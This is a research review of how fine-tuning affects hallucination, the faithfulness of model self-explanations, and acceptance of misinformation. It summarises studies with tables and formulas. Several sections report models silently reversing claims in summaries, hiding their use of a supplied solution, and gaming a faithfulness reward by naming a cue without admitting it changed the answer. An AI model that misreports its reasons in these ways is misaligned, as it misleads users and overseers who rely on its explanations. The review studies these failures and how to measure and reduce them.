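Researchers have long suspected that training a student model on a teacher's answers can lead it to make things up, even when the answers are accurate. If an answer contains a fact the student never learned, the student has to produce something it has no basis for.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with short factual questions. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question 170 times, varying the examples in the prompt, and called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. Then they fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

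The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the point where accuracy on separate development questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Further training taught it the rest and made it worse at other questions. The researchers summarised the results as

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*,

where *k* and *u* are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each divided by the size of the dataset. In a dataset that is half unknown, learning all of the known half and nothing else gives 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6%. Learning the unknown half as well brings accuracy down to 36.4%. The damage was severe when every example was unknown. Accuracy on questions that the original model had reliably answered was 95.6% with early stopping and 55.8% after 50 passes.

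In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on newer models, then fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 15,000 Alpaca examples. They tested it on 229 facts that it had reliably gotten right before the fine-tuning.

| Passes through the data | Standard fine-tuning | Self-distillation | Attention layers only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
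| 0 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 81.7% |
| 1 | 82.1% | 81.7% | 85.6% |
| 2 | 84.3% | 83.4% | 85.2% |
| 3 | 86.9% | 84.7% | 85.2% |
| 4 | 80.3% | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| 5 | 79.5% | 85.2% | 86.0% |

With standard fine-tuning, accuracy rises for three passes and then falls. The initial rise is consistent with the hope that instruction data help a model use what it knows. After four passes, a model judge preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to reference answers 50.5% of the time, up from 38.8% for the base model. A developer who relied on the judge's ratings and stopped there would have a model with better-rated answers but less accurate recall than it had one pass earlier.

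The fall from the peak is about 17 of the 229 facts. A peak chosen after seeing the results always looks a little high, but the experiment is still good evidence that more training on Alpaca can undo an early gain. The net loss from start to finish is only about six facts, which could be chance, so the experiment is weak evidence that Alpaca leaves a model with less knowledge than it had before.

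Both remedies in the table seem to prevent the decline. Self-distillation penalizes the student when its probabilities drift from those of an earlier copy of itself. The other method updates only the attention layers, which keeps the student from learning many new facts. Its answers were rated a little lower, at 47.2%.

Kaplan and colleagues also investigated why the forgetting happens by teaching the model which countries a million invented places were in. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the invented places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", but by no more than 4 when the names were random codes. New facts therefore seem to overwrite old ones about similar things, since a general habit of guessing should have done similar harm with both kinds of name.

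I would limit that conclusion to facts the model once knew, because the test included only those. A habit of guessing would show up on questions the model could never answer. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions the way the unfamiliar examples in their training data were answered. If those examples came with confident explanations, the models would presumably write confident explanations too.

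None of these experiments scored explanations, but explanations probably contain more facts that are new to the student model than bare answers do. A small student may have learned that Masahiro Mori was a roboticist but nothing about the uncanny valley, and training it on GPT-4's answer about robotics would include both.

### Longer answers and inherited mistakes

Peng and colleagues compared a model trained on GPT-4's answers to the Alpaca instructions with one trained on text-davinci-003's answers. Raters found the GPT-4-trained model more helpful in 54% of comparisons and less helpful in 20%. On honesty, which covered both giving true information and admitting uncertainty, most comparisons were ties, and the model trained on text-davinci-003's answers was slightly ahead. GPT-4's answers also tend to be longer, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from that of other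 differences between the two sets of answers.

Longer explanations have more chances for error. If each claim in an explanation is false with probability *e*, independently of the others, at least one of *n* claims is false with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*. When *e* is 2%, this probability is about 6% for three claims and 18% for ten. More claims also give a careful reader more to check, as GPT-4's faulty search pattern did.

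That search pattern is also an inherited mistake, since fine-tuning on it rewards the student for writing that the pattern matches "milk". Wang and colleagues argue that flawed examples still help a model learn to follow instructions, because most are partly correct or at least in the right format. This is reasonable for instruction-following, but an explanation in the right format with the wrong content misleads people.

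Some errors don't come from the teacher. Taori and colleagues' model gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although Dodoma replaced it in 1974. They found such errors common even compared with its teacher, text-davinci-003. Asking the teacher the same question would help separate inherited errors from new ones.

### Cleaning the data

Developers soon began to repair Alpaca. *CoachLM* (2023), which revises instruction data automatically, lists AlpaGasus, which is a filtered subset, and Alpaca-cleaned, which has some of the noise removed. This cleaning should reduce inherited mistakes if the checker can recognise them. A language model used as the checker may favour wrong answers that come with a justification, as Cai and colleagues' judges did.

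Checking for truth can't filter out facts that a model doesn't know, because those facts are true. Different models also know different facts, so one cleaned dataset won't suit them all. Gekhman and colleagues found that removing unknown examples prevented most of the damage from longer training but made almost no difference when they stopped training early. Training on facts that the model sometimes got right gave higher accuracy (43.6%) than training on facts that it always got right (40.5%). Mixing familiar facts back in is only a partial remedy, according to *How do language models learn facts?* (2025).

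### Data built around explanations

Explanations are a by-product in Alpaca's data, but Microsoft's Orca project (2023) built its data around them, training a smaller model on GPT-4's detailed, step-by-step explanations. More recent datasets contain long reasoning traces from models such as DeepSeek-R1.

These data can change the order of answer and explanation. When the reasoning comes first, the training objective becomes

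log *p*_θ(*z* | *x*) + log *p*_θ(*a* | *x*, *z*).

The second term rewards the student for predicting the answer from the question and the reasoning together. Unlike training on answer-first data, this gives the student an incentive to use the reasoning when it makes the answer easier to predict, which could make explanations more faithful. But the student can still ignore the reasoning when the question alone is enough, and the first term still rewards imitating the teacher's reasons.

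Reasoning traces also contain many examples of a model correcting itself, which common instruction datasets mostly lack. Tsui found that training on such examples helps models catch their own errors. So for wrong answers, the kind of explanations a model is trained on may matter more than the number.

### Whether the number of domains matters

All of these mechanisms could operate in a dataset with many domains, but learning when to explain is the only one that clearly depends on variety. An experiment to isolate the effect of variety would have to change the number of domains while keeping the teacher and the amount of data fixed.

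Gudibande and colleagues used ChatGPT as the teacher for both datasets, but their broad dataset was many times larger than the narrow one, and the narrow one closely matched the test. Wang and colleagues compared datasets that were closer in size. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 50,000 examples from each of two existing collections and compared the results with those from their own data, *Self-Instruct*, on 119 unseen tasks. The scores, which measure overlap with reference answers, were 37.9 and 49.5 for the existing collections, 39.9 for *Self-Instruct*, and 6.8 for GPT-3 without fine-tuning. However, the collection that scored 49.5 shared its style and format with the test, and the answers in the three datasets had different authors. Gekhman and colleagues controlled dataset size very carefully, but they varied the share of unknown facts.

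A suitable experiment would be fairly inexpensive. Researchers could have one teacher model answer 10,000 questions from a single domain, 10,000 spread over five domains and 10,000 spread over 25, then train the same base model separately on each set. Wang and colleagues report that fewer examples per task didn't harm performance on unseen tasks, so having fewer examples per domain need not invalidate the comparison. The sets would also need similar answer lengths and shares of facts that the base model doesn't know, because differences in either, rather than the variety of tasks, could explain a difference in misleading explanations.

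## Base and instruction-tuned models compared

No one appears to have run that experiment, but several teams have compared instruction-tuned models with their base models. Most of these comparisons measure the combined effect of everything a developer did after pretraining. Only a few examine the explanations models give for their own answers, and those few have conflicting results.

### Shared causes inside the network

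Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, compared the base and tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 at three sizes: 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They used activation patching, which locates the parts of a network's computation that an output depends on. One of their questions describes two girls decorating a Christmas tree in a room with blue curtains, and asks whether it follows that the girls are in a room with red curtains. The method works like this:

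1. Run the model on the question and save the internal values that each layer computes for each token. The right answer is "No".
2. Change "blue" to "red" and run the model again. "No" should now be much less probable.
3. Run the changed question once more, but at one token and one layer, put back the saved values. If "No" becomes more probable again, the answer depends on what the network computed there.
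4. Repeat this for every layer and for every token from the changed word onwards. The result is a grid of effects on the answer.
5. Make a second grid for the explanation, averaging the effects over its tokens.

Causal Faithfulness (CaF) is the cosine similarity between the answer's grid, *A*, and the explanation's grid, *E*:

CaF = Σ *AᵢEᵢ* / √(Σ *Aᵢ*² · Σ *Eᵢ*²).

CaF is 1 if both grids have the same pattern and 0 if the patterns are unrelated, and it can be negative. The overall size of the effects doesn't matter. For example, if three positions have effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on the answer and 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 on the explanation, CaF is 1. If the effects on the explanation are in the opposite order, CaF is 0.46.

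CC-SHAP, Parcalabescu and Frank's measure, makes the same kind of comparison, but only for the input words. The table gives both scores multiplied by 100, with the base model's score before each arrow and the tuned model's after it.

| Task | Size | Accuracy (%) | CaF | CC-SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoS-E | 2B | 42 → 58 | 13 → 25 | 62 → 74 |
| CoS-E | 9B | 58 → 76 | 18 → 39 | 35 → 89 |
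| CoS-E | 27B | 68 → 76 | 34 → 37 | 40 → 15 |
| e-SNLI | 2B | 59 → 64 | 8 → 11 | 65 → 64 |
| e-SNLI | 9B | 82 → 90 | 26 → 41 | 37 → 91 |
| e-SNLI | 27B | 91 → 90 | 34 → 39 | 62 → 54 |
| ComVE | 2B | 52 → 69 | −6 → 44 | 82 → 98 |
| ComVE | 9B | 68 → 91 | 24 → 40 | 47 → 91 |
| ComVE | 27B | 86 → 95 | 39 → 51 | 82 → 76 |

CaF rises in all nine pairs, by 15 points on average, or 11 without the unusually large rise for the 2B model on ComVE. CC-SHAP falls in four pairs, including all three for the 27B model, so the two measures move in opposite directions for the largest model on every task.

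Yeo and colleagues trust CC-SHAP less because it tests the model on odd combinations of words that the model has probably never seen. They changed a few words in a sentence and checked whether each method gave those words more weight than the rest. Activation patching did so in nearly 95% of cases, and SHAP, the technique behind CC-SHAP, did so much less often. But this check favours patching. Restoring the network's early values at the changed words largely undoes the change, so patching was almost certain to give those words a lot of weight.

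The CaF result also depends partly on comparing layers. When the researchers combined the layers and compared only tokens, the score fell slightly for two of the nine pairs, the 2B and 27B models on e-SNLI.

The tuned model was more accurate in eight of the nine pairs, and within each type of model, the more accurate ones tended to have higher CaF. Higher accuracy may therefore explain some of the gain in CaF, but probably not all of it. On ComVE, the tuned 2B model and the base 9B model had almost the same accuracy (69% and 68%), but the tuned model's CaF was 44 and the base model's was 24. These comparisons are rough because each task had only 100 questions.

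The prompts also differed, with three solved examples before each question for the base models and none for the tuned models. A base model's explanation is likely to imitate the ones in its examples. The grid doesn't cover those examples because they come before the changed word, so it may miss much of what shaped the explanation. That could lower a base model's CaF for reasons unrelated to its training.

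CaF also doesn't measure the quality of an explanation's content. To the question "What kind of parents make the happiest child?", both 27B models answered "loving couple". The tuned model sensibly explained that such a couple provides a supportive and nurturing environment, and its CaF was 0.56. The base model wrote that birth, sex and adoption are all related to parents but that "loving couple" describes parents best. This hardly explains anything, yet its CaF was 0.70. An explanation that just repeated the answer might also score high, since similar computation would produce both. A high CaF is evidence that an answer and its explanation have common causes, but the reader may not learn what those causes were.

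Yeo and colleagues also ran the original counterfactual test, on which the tuned models scored higher in all nine pairs. For the 9B model on e-SNLI, the score rose from 14 to 64. However, their version counts an explanation as faithful whenever the inserted words do not change the answer, which happened on 10% to 70% of questions with tuned models. Some of the improvement may therefore arise only because inserted words change tuned models' answers less often.

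### The same models judged by the words they mention

Siegel and colleagues (2025) compared 34 pairs of base and tuned models, including all six of these Gemma models. They used e-SNLI, ComVE and ECQA, whose everyday multiple-choice questions resemble those in CoS-E. With much the same material, they found no consistent advantage for tuned models.

Every model received ten solved examples. The examples for base models always included explanations written by people. Tuned models received examples with or without explanations, sometimes along with an instruction about length.

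The phi-CCT scores explanations higher when they mention the inserted words that changed an answer and leave out those that did not. Tuned models scored best on ECQA and base models on e-SNLI. The difference seems to come largely from length, as the type of model that wrote shorter explanations scored higher on both datasets. Base models wrote explanations about as long as the human ones in their examples, which made them shorter than the tuned models' explanations on e-SNLI and ComVE but longer on ECQA. When tuned models were also given the human explanations, their own moved closer to the human length.

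A longer explanation tends to mention more of the influential words and more of the irrelevant ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a base model mentions 30% of the influential words and 10% of the others. Its tuned version mentions 60% of the influential words and 30% of the others by default, but matches the base model's figures when told to be concise. Users of the tuned model can choose how much detail they get, but at the shorter length the model is no better than the base model at picking out the influential words. It would be better if it mentioned, say, 45% of them and still only 10% of the others.

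Siegel and colleagues found that instruction tuning let models control the length of their explanations but did not clearly improve the trade-off. Larger models had a better trade-off, while a base model and its tuned version often fell at different points on the same trade-off curve.

The two studies can both be right, because an answer and its explanation could come to share more causes without the explanation naming those causes any better. Siegel and colleagues' result is more relevant to a reader who wants to know what decided an answer, and it covers many more models, although its test is narrow. Together, the studies give little reason to expect a model's explanations to be more faithful just because it is tuned.

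An appendix to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* follows Olmo 3, a recent open model, from pretraining through instruction fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. It measures faithfulness by how much Olmo's explanations help another model predict Olmo's behaviour. Training after the base stage may have improved faithfulness overall, but the instruction data for the Instruct version lowered it. This result covers only one family of models, but it is the most direct evidence here of how instruction data affect faithfulness in this sense.

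### When faithfulness means fidelity to a text

Other before-and-after studies use "faithfulness" to mean that a response is consistent with a text the user supplied. A summary can be faithful in this sense even if the model misreports its own reasons. A faithful summary of a false text will also be false.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dancing in Chains*, trained Meta's LLaMA-7B to answer questions and write summaries from supplied passages, then fine-tuned it on instruction data covering many kinds of task. The second stage raised its score for following instructions from 0.30 to 0.74, but lowered its faithfulness to the passage from 0.82 to 0.55 on tasks that required full sentences. A separate model scored faithfulness by judging whether the passage implied each sentence. Responses also became longer, which gives a model more room to add unsupported claims, but faithfulness dropped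 substantially even among responses no longer than the reference answers.

This study is unusually relevant because its second stage used multi-domain instruction data and no preference training. But the researchers had removed examples with supplied passages from those data to avoid overlap with the earlier training. The model may simply have lost a skill because it was no longer trained on such examples, and single-domain data without passages might have caused the same loss. Testing this would have required training another copy on an equally large single-domain dataset without passages.

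Hong, Gema and colleagues (2024), in *The Hallucinations Leaderboard*, scored models separately on fidelity to the input and on knowledge of the world. These are the changes from each base model, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Base model | Tuned version | Fidelity to the input | Factual accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 Chat | +0.8 | +2.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | Vicuna | −0.8 | +11.3 |
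| Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 Chat | +2.6 | +0.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral Instruct | +4.6 | −4.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Zephyr | −2.5 | −0.3 |
| Mistral 7B | OpenHermes | +5.3 | +2.0 |
| Falcon 7B | Falcon Instruct | +0.8 | −2.8 |

Hong and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models stick more closely to their input but doesn't reliably make them more accurate. The fidelity score is an average that includes tests of following instructions, so some improvement was almost inevitable, yet Vicuna and Zephyr still got worse. The three models built on Mistral 7B are the most informative because they share a base but differ by nearly 8 points on fidelity and nearly 7 on accuracy. How a developer tunes a model evidently matters a lot, and averaging over tuned models hides this.

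### Accepting false information from users

One of Hong and colleagues' tests replaces the right answer in a passage with a wrong one and rewards the model for repeating it. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, treat much the same behaviour as a failure. They selected questions that a model could answer correctly on its own, then gave it a paragraph arguing for a wrong answer. For example, one paragraph argues that Virginia was the first US state because English colonists founded Jamestown there in 1607. (The right answer is Delaware.)

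The table shows how often models switched to the wrong answer on one set of factual questions. The false paragraph appeared either as a message from the user or as an earlier message from the model.

| Model | From the user: base | From the user: tuned | From the model: base | From the model: tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.3% | 77.3% | 66.4% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.7% | 92.4% | 65.9% | 88.2% |
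| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.6% | 84.6% | 78.7% | 86.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.6% | 84.3% | 62.4% | 82.9% |

Across three sets of questions, instruction-tuned models accepted more false information from the user than their base versions did in all 12 comparisons. Han and colleagues describe this as a shift of influence from the model's own messages to the user's. That description fits Llama 3, but the other three models mostly became more likely to accept false information from both.

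The prompt told the models to choose an answer "based on the document", so a model that accepted the false paragraph was arguably following instructions, which tuned models do better. But instruction-following can't be the whole explanation. Telling the models to use their own knowledge if the document seemed wrong cut acceptance by 69% for GPT-4o but made little difference to the tuned open models.

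The prompt also instructed the models not to explain their choices, so the study can't show whether they would have defended the false answers. They probably would have, since the paragraph already contains an argument they could use.

### Correcting a source without telling the reader

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. They had models summarise 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair were identical except that one made a claim the model was expected to agree with and the other made a conflicting claim. The researchers measured how much more often the models reported the first claim as written than the conflicting one. A gap of zero would mean that agreement made no difference.

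| Model | Gap after instruction fine-tuning (points) | Gap after preference training (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 |

The way models failed also changed. On unsafe or socially sensitive documents, the 70B model silently reversed the claim in 6.2% of its summaries after instruction fine-tuning and in 46.9% after preference training. The share of summaries that openly hedged the claim rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. A reversed claim is harder for a reader to notice than a hedge because it looks like an ordinary summary. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that preference training penalises models heavily for passing on a false or harmful claim and only lightly for an inaccurate summary.

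These results agree with Han and colleagues' on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the only open model that both studies tested, though the two sets of results may seem contradictory. The model accepted 92.4% of the false paragraphs in the table above, and its gap in the summary test was only 7.2 points, so it mostly accepted the text in both cases. The gap was much larger for the 70B version, at 26.1 points.

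In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained simple classifiers to read from a model's internal activations whether it treats a statement as true. They then measured how often a belief survived when they combined it with other statements that the model accepted or was unsure about. Beliefs were more stable in the tuned model than in its base model in 28 of 36 comparisons. Tuned models could still be more credulous towards users, because Han and colleagues tested them with paragraphs that argued against answers they already knew. Greater stability is welcome when a belief is true, but it could also lead a model to defend a mistake more consistently, and the average doesn't distinguish between these cases.

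### Why none of this isolates the number of domains

A released model differs from its base in many ways. Its developer has trained it on more text, in a new format, with answers from particular people or models, and usually with preference training. The gaps for Tulu 3 show that attributing the whole difference to instruction data could be misleading. Han and colleagues note that the developers of the models they studied don't disclose their tuning methods or data, so outsiders can't separate the causes.

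Comparing a base model with a version fine-tuned only on instructions excludes the effects of preference training. Because the base model has seen no instruction data, the comparison tests whether such data have an effect, but data from a single domain might have the same effect.

Zahraei and colleagues came closest to the right method when they trained a model without the safety examples in its data. Its gap was still 8.7 points after instruction fine-tuning, and preference training added another 11.5, so the safety examples can't be the only cause. A similar experiment could remove domains instead.

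### A controlled test

A fair comparison of datasets covering one, five and 25 domains needs more than the same base model, the same teacher and equal amounts of data.

The comparison needs perhaps five single-domain datasets and five different groups of five domains, because a model trained only on maths will differ from one trained only on grammar for reasons unrelated to breadth. Each training run also needs repeating with a different random seed, since two runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models.

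Each dataset should come in two versions, one with explanations and one with only the answers, to separate what a model gains by learning the tasks from what it gains by learning to explain. Training on the answers alone may do little to improve faithfulness. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), models trained only on the correct answers often improved by less than 0.01, and some got worse.

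The researchers would test each model before and after identical preference training, using questions from domains that none of the datasets cover. They should give all the models, including the base model, the same solved examples and ask for explanations of several lengths. In a separate test, they would not ask for explanations, to measure how often each tuned model gives them anyway.

| Failure | Test | Result to report |
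| --- | --- | --- |
| Opinion presented as fact | Raters label sentences without knowing which model wrote them | Share of explanations with at least one such sentence |
| Defence of a wrong answer | Questions that every model gets wrong | Share of explanations that support the answer with false or irrelevant claims |
| Misreported reasons | Hints and small edits that can change the answer | How often they change it, and how often the explanation mentions them |

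Using questions that every model gets wrong keeps differences in accuracy from affecting the second comparison. The third requires measuring both how often a hint changes the answer and how often the explanation then mentions the hint. If a hint changes a share *s* of the answers, and explanations mention it in a share *m* of those cases, the share of all answers with an unreported influence is *s*(1 − *m*). Suppose a narrowly trained model has *s* = 0.4 and *m* = 0.2, which gives 32%. Broad training could halve this to 16% by making the model half as easy to sway (*s* = 0.2) or three times as likely to mention the hint (*m* = 0.6). Only the second change would make its explanations more honest. If *m* fell while *s* stayed the same, more of the hint's influence would go unreported after broad training.

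The test would need far more explanations than the 137 in Kunz and Kuhlmann's study. Raters would have to read about 1,900 explanations for each of the two conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in opinionated explanations from 6% to 4% at the 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in bad defences of wrong answers would take about 390 per condition. These figures assume that the explanations are independent, but explanations from the same training run share that run's quirks, so it would be better to collect them from several runs.

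The tests before preference training matter most for the question about domains. If broad data made explanations more honest and preference training then reversed the gain, comparing base models with finished models would show no change.

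## Training models to report their reasons

Preference training can make explanations less honest, because reward models are given only the text. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B maths problems with a "math book" containing the solution, and told it not to use the solutions. They sampled 16 responses to each problem and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. This raised accuracy from 75.2% with a single response to 93.6%, but lowered the share of responses that acknowledged using the book from 2.7% to 1.7%. Accuracy was 15 points lower when an unrelated solution replaced the right one, so the model was relying on the book. Misleading explanations became less common when the researchers gave the reward model evidence of whether the solution had affected the answer.

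To train a model to report its reasons, researchers change the input, record any effect on the answer, and train the model on the results. They can't write the correct explanations in advance because two models may give the same answer for different reasons.

### One-word explanations

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, worked with Tulu 2, a family of instruction-tuned Llama 2 models. Once a model had given a text *x* the label *ŷ*, they blanked out one word *w* at a time and calculated its influence:

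*I*(*w*) = *p*(*ŷ* | *x*) − *p*(*ŷ* | *x* without *w*).

In "I hate waking up early", which the model labels negative, the most influential word might be "hate". The researchers turned that word into an explanation in one of three styles:

- Attribution: name the word ("hate").
- Redaction: repeat the text with the word blanked out.
- Counterfactual: replace the word so that the label should change ("I love waking up early").

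Each model trained on 50,000 such explanations for one task and one style, mixed with 10,000 examples from its original instruction data so that it wouldn't forget other skills. The three tasks were judging the sentiment of tweets, the relation between two sentences and the topic of news stories. An explanation passed the test if editing the input according to it changed the model's label. The table shows the pass rates, averaged over the tasks.

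| Model | Style | Before training | Trained on correct labels only | Trained on explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | Attribution | 19% | 14% | 32% |
| 7B | Redaction | 19% | 17% | 32% |
| 7B | Counterfactual | 11% | 8% | 22% |
| 13B | Attribution | 17% | 14% | 28% |
| 13B | Redaction | 19% | 16% | 26% |
| 13B | Counterfactual | 20% | 17% | 40% |

Training on explanations raised 15 of the 18 faithfulness scores. Training on correct labels raised accuracy to about 90% on every task, but it lowered 12 of the faithfulness scores and raised none by more than 4 points. Getting better at a task evidently didn't teach the models to explain how they did it. Some of the drop may come from the test itself, since changing one word is less likely to change a more confident model's answer.

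One-word explanations can't achieve pass rates much higher than these. When there are only two labels, as with the tweets, and blanking out the most influential word doesn't change the label, blanking out any other single word won't either. For the 7B model, the constructed attribution explanations for tweets passed only 34% of the time. The model's own explanations passed 12% of the time before training and 30% after. Many of the explanations that still fail may therefore be accurate.

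When the 7B model could name any number of words, training on attribution raised its pass rate on tweets from 22% to 45%. Blanking out more words makes the label more likely to change, but the attribution-trained models also did better when Doi and colleagues compared explanations of equal length. The other two styles did not consistently show this advantage. Attribution was also the only style that reliably helped on unseen tasks, though the gains were small. Training the 13B model on tweets raised its score by 7 points on sentence pairs and 4 points on news. The models had learned more than a format, because those trained to name influential words also got better at removing or replacing them.

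### Rewarding the right mentions

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained models to write explanations in full sentences. They based their reward on the phi-CCT, which measures how well the inserted words that explanations mention match those that changed the answer. A correlation needs many examples, so each explanation gets a simpler reward. It earns 1 if it mentions an insertion that changed the answer or leaves out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. One round of training works like this:

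1. Take a question with an inserted word or an inserted opinion, such as "My colleague said the answer is C." The researchers recorded before training whether the insertion changed the model's answer.
2. Give the model the altered question and its answer to it, and have it write 16 explanations.
3. Search each explanation for the inserted word, or for the person whose opinion it was, and assign the rewards.
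4. Subtract the group's average reward from each explanation's reward, and divide by the group's standard deviation.
5. Adjust the model so that explanations with positive results become more probable and those with negative results less probable.

Suppose an insertion changed the answer and 4 of the 16 explanations mention it. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the normalized reward is +1.73 for those four and −0.58 for the other twelve. If all 16 earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

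Half of the insertions in the data had changed the answer. The models trained on sentence pairs and questions about social situations. The held-out tasks were common-sense judgements and yes-or-no questions that require several facts to answer.

| Model | Insertion | Familiar tasks: before | After | Held-out tasks: before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Single words | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
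| Llama 3.1 8B | Opinions | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 8B | Single words | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 8B | Opinions | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

The gains for opinions are large, especially Qwen's on held-out tasks. For single words, neither model scored even 0.1 on held-out tasks after training.

The balanced data also make the scores higher than they would be in ordinary use. If both kinds of error are equally common, Llama's score of 0.66 means that its explanations mention 83% of the opinions that changed its answer and 17% of those that didn't. If 5% of the opinions changed the answer, the same rates would give a score of only 0.36.

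Cheah and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. For single-word insertions, the correlation between Qwen's replies and the truth rose from 0.24 to 0.55. The fine-tuned models still failed to mention these influences when they explained their answers.

### Could a shortcut pass the test?

The inserted opinions always favoured a wrong answer. A model that is usually right could therefore score well by mentioning the opinion whenever its answer matches the opinion. This rule requires no knowledge of the model's own reasons and would work on any task with the same kind of hint. At least one published example doesn't fit the rule, because both trained models agreed with an opinion attributed to the user's family but correctly didn't mention it in their explanations, since they would have given the same answer without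 it. A better test would also include opinions that favour the right answer.

A model can also earn the reward by mentioning an influence without revealing that it changed the answer. In one example, Qwen was asked whether a cyclist riding down a road is fixing his bike, and a colleague's opinion changed its answer from "no" to "maybe" (option C). The trained model gave other reasons for "maybe", then added, "The colleague's answer of C is correct." A reader would think the model had reached its answer independently and then found that the colleague agreed.

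Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, studied a simpler version of this problem. They trained small models to report internal values, such as the activation of a single neuron. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports closely matched the true values on normal text. But when the researchers overwrote the values, the reports often didn't change to match, especially for later layers of the network. The models had learned to estimate the values from other information, a failure the researchers call "causal bypass". Including overwritten values in training removed most of this bypass.

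Models seem to have some useful inside information about how they work, though a neuron's activation is much simpler than a reason for rejecting a loan. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on the results of interpretability methods, including measurements of which input tokens affected an answer. Training a model to explain itself generally worked better than training another model to explain it, even when the other model was more capable.

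### Reasoning that lets others predict the answer

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained a model on the reasoning it writes before its answer. They added cues to questions, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and had a second model read the reasoning and predict what the first model would answer without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to acknowledge the cue's influence. It had up to ten attempts, and the researchers trained it on a rewrite only if the second model then predicted correctly.

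With this method, the second model detected 87% of the influential cues on sentence pairs for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, up from 12%. False alarms stayed below 3%. A monitor that was given only the answers barely improved, so the gain came from the reasoning. The method also worked on kinds of cues not used in training.

It did much less for cues that argue against an answer, such as a fake code comment marking one option as incorrect. The researchers combined detection and false alarms into a single score,

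√(detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)).

For Qwen3-235B, this score rose from 34% to 72% on cues that favoured an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on cues against one. When Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-120b on ordinary variations of a question instead of planted cues, predictions improved by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, that gain came from more consistent answers rather than better reasoning. Training on cues didn't help with these variations, nor did training on the variations help with cues, so a model trained to report one kind of influence may still fail to report others.

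### Accuracy, readability and other tests

Doi and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy from training on explanations, but on news topics, training on attribution explanations lowered the 7B model's accuracy from 75% to 53% and the 13B model's from 82% to 60%. Attribution was also the explanation style whose gains transferred best. Hase and Potts found a loss of only 1 or 2 points in most cases. Cheah and colleagues didn't measure accuracy.

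Their trained models wrote shorter explanations, particularly when they didn't mention the insertion. Shorter explanations are easier to read but may leave out context that a person needs to check the answer. Neither Cheah's team nor Doi's asked people to judge the explanations. Such judgements could also mislead developers, since *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that asking models to identify evidence before editing a text made their explanations look more human but less faithful.

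An improvement on one faithfulness test doesn't guarantee an improvement on another. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models on one test at a time and tried them on the rest. Among four tests that alter the written reasoning, training on one improved results on another in 96 of 144 comparisons. Some goals conflict. One test plants a mistake in the reasoning and checks that the answer changes, while another rewords the reasoning and checks that the answer stays the same. Training on the first worsened results on the second in 8 of 12 cases.

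A better training target was a test that makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind a reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. Training on this target improved results on the tests of written reasoning in 47 of 55 comparisons.

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, found a similar limit for explanations written after the answer. They sampled five explanations for each question and trained the model to prefer the one that relied on the same input words as the answer. The gains carried over to other question sets, but not to a different method of measuring which words mattered.

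These studies all rely mainly on tasks with a fixed set of answers, where a changed answer is easy to detect. If someone asks for travel advice and the wording of the reply changes slightly, it is much harder to tell whether the advice itself has changed. Sun and colleagues note that researchers have barely explored how to measure faithfulness for such open-ended tasks, so there is little basis yet for rewarding it.

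### Honest reports of bad reasons

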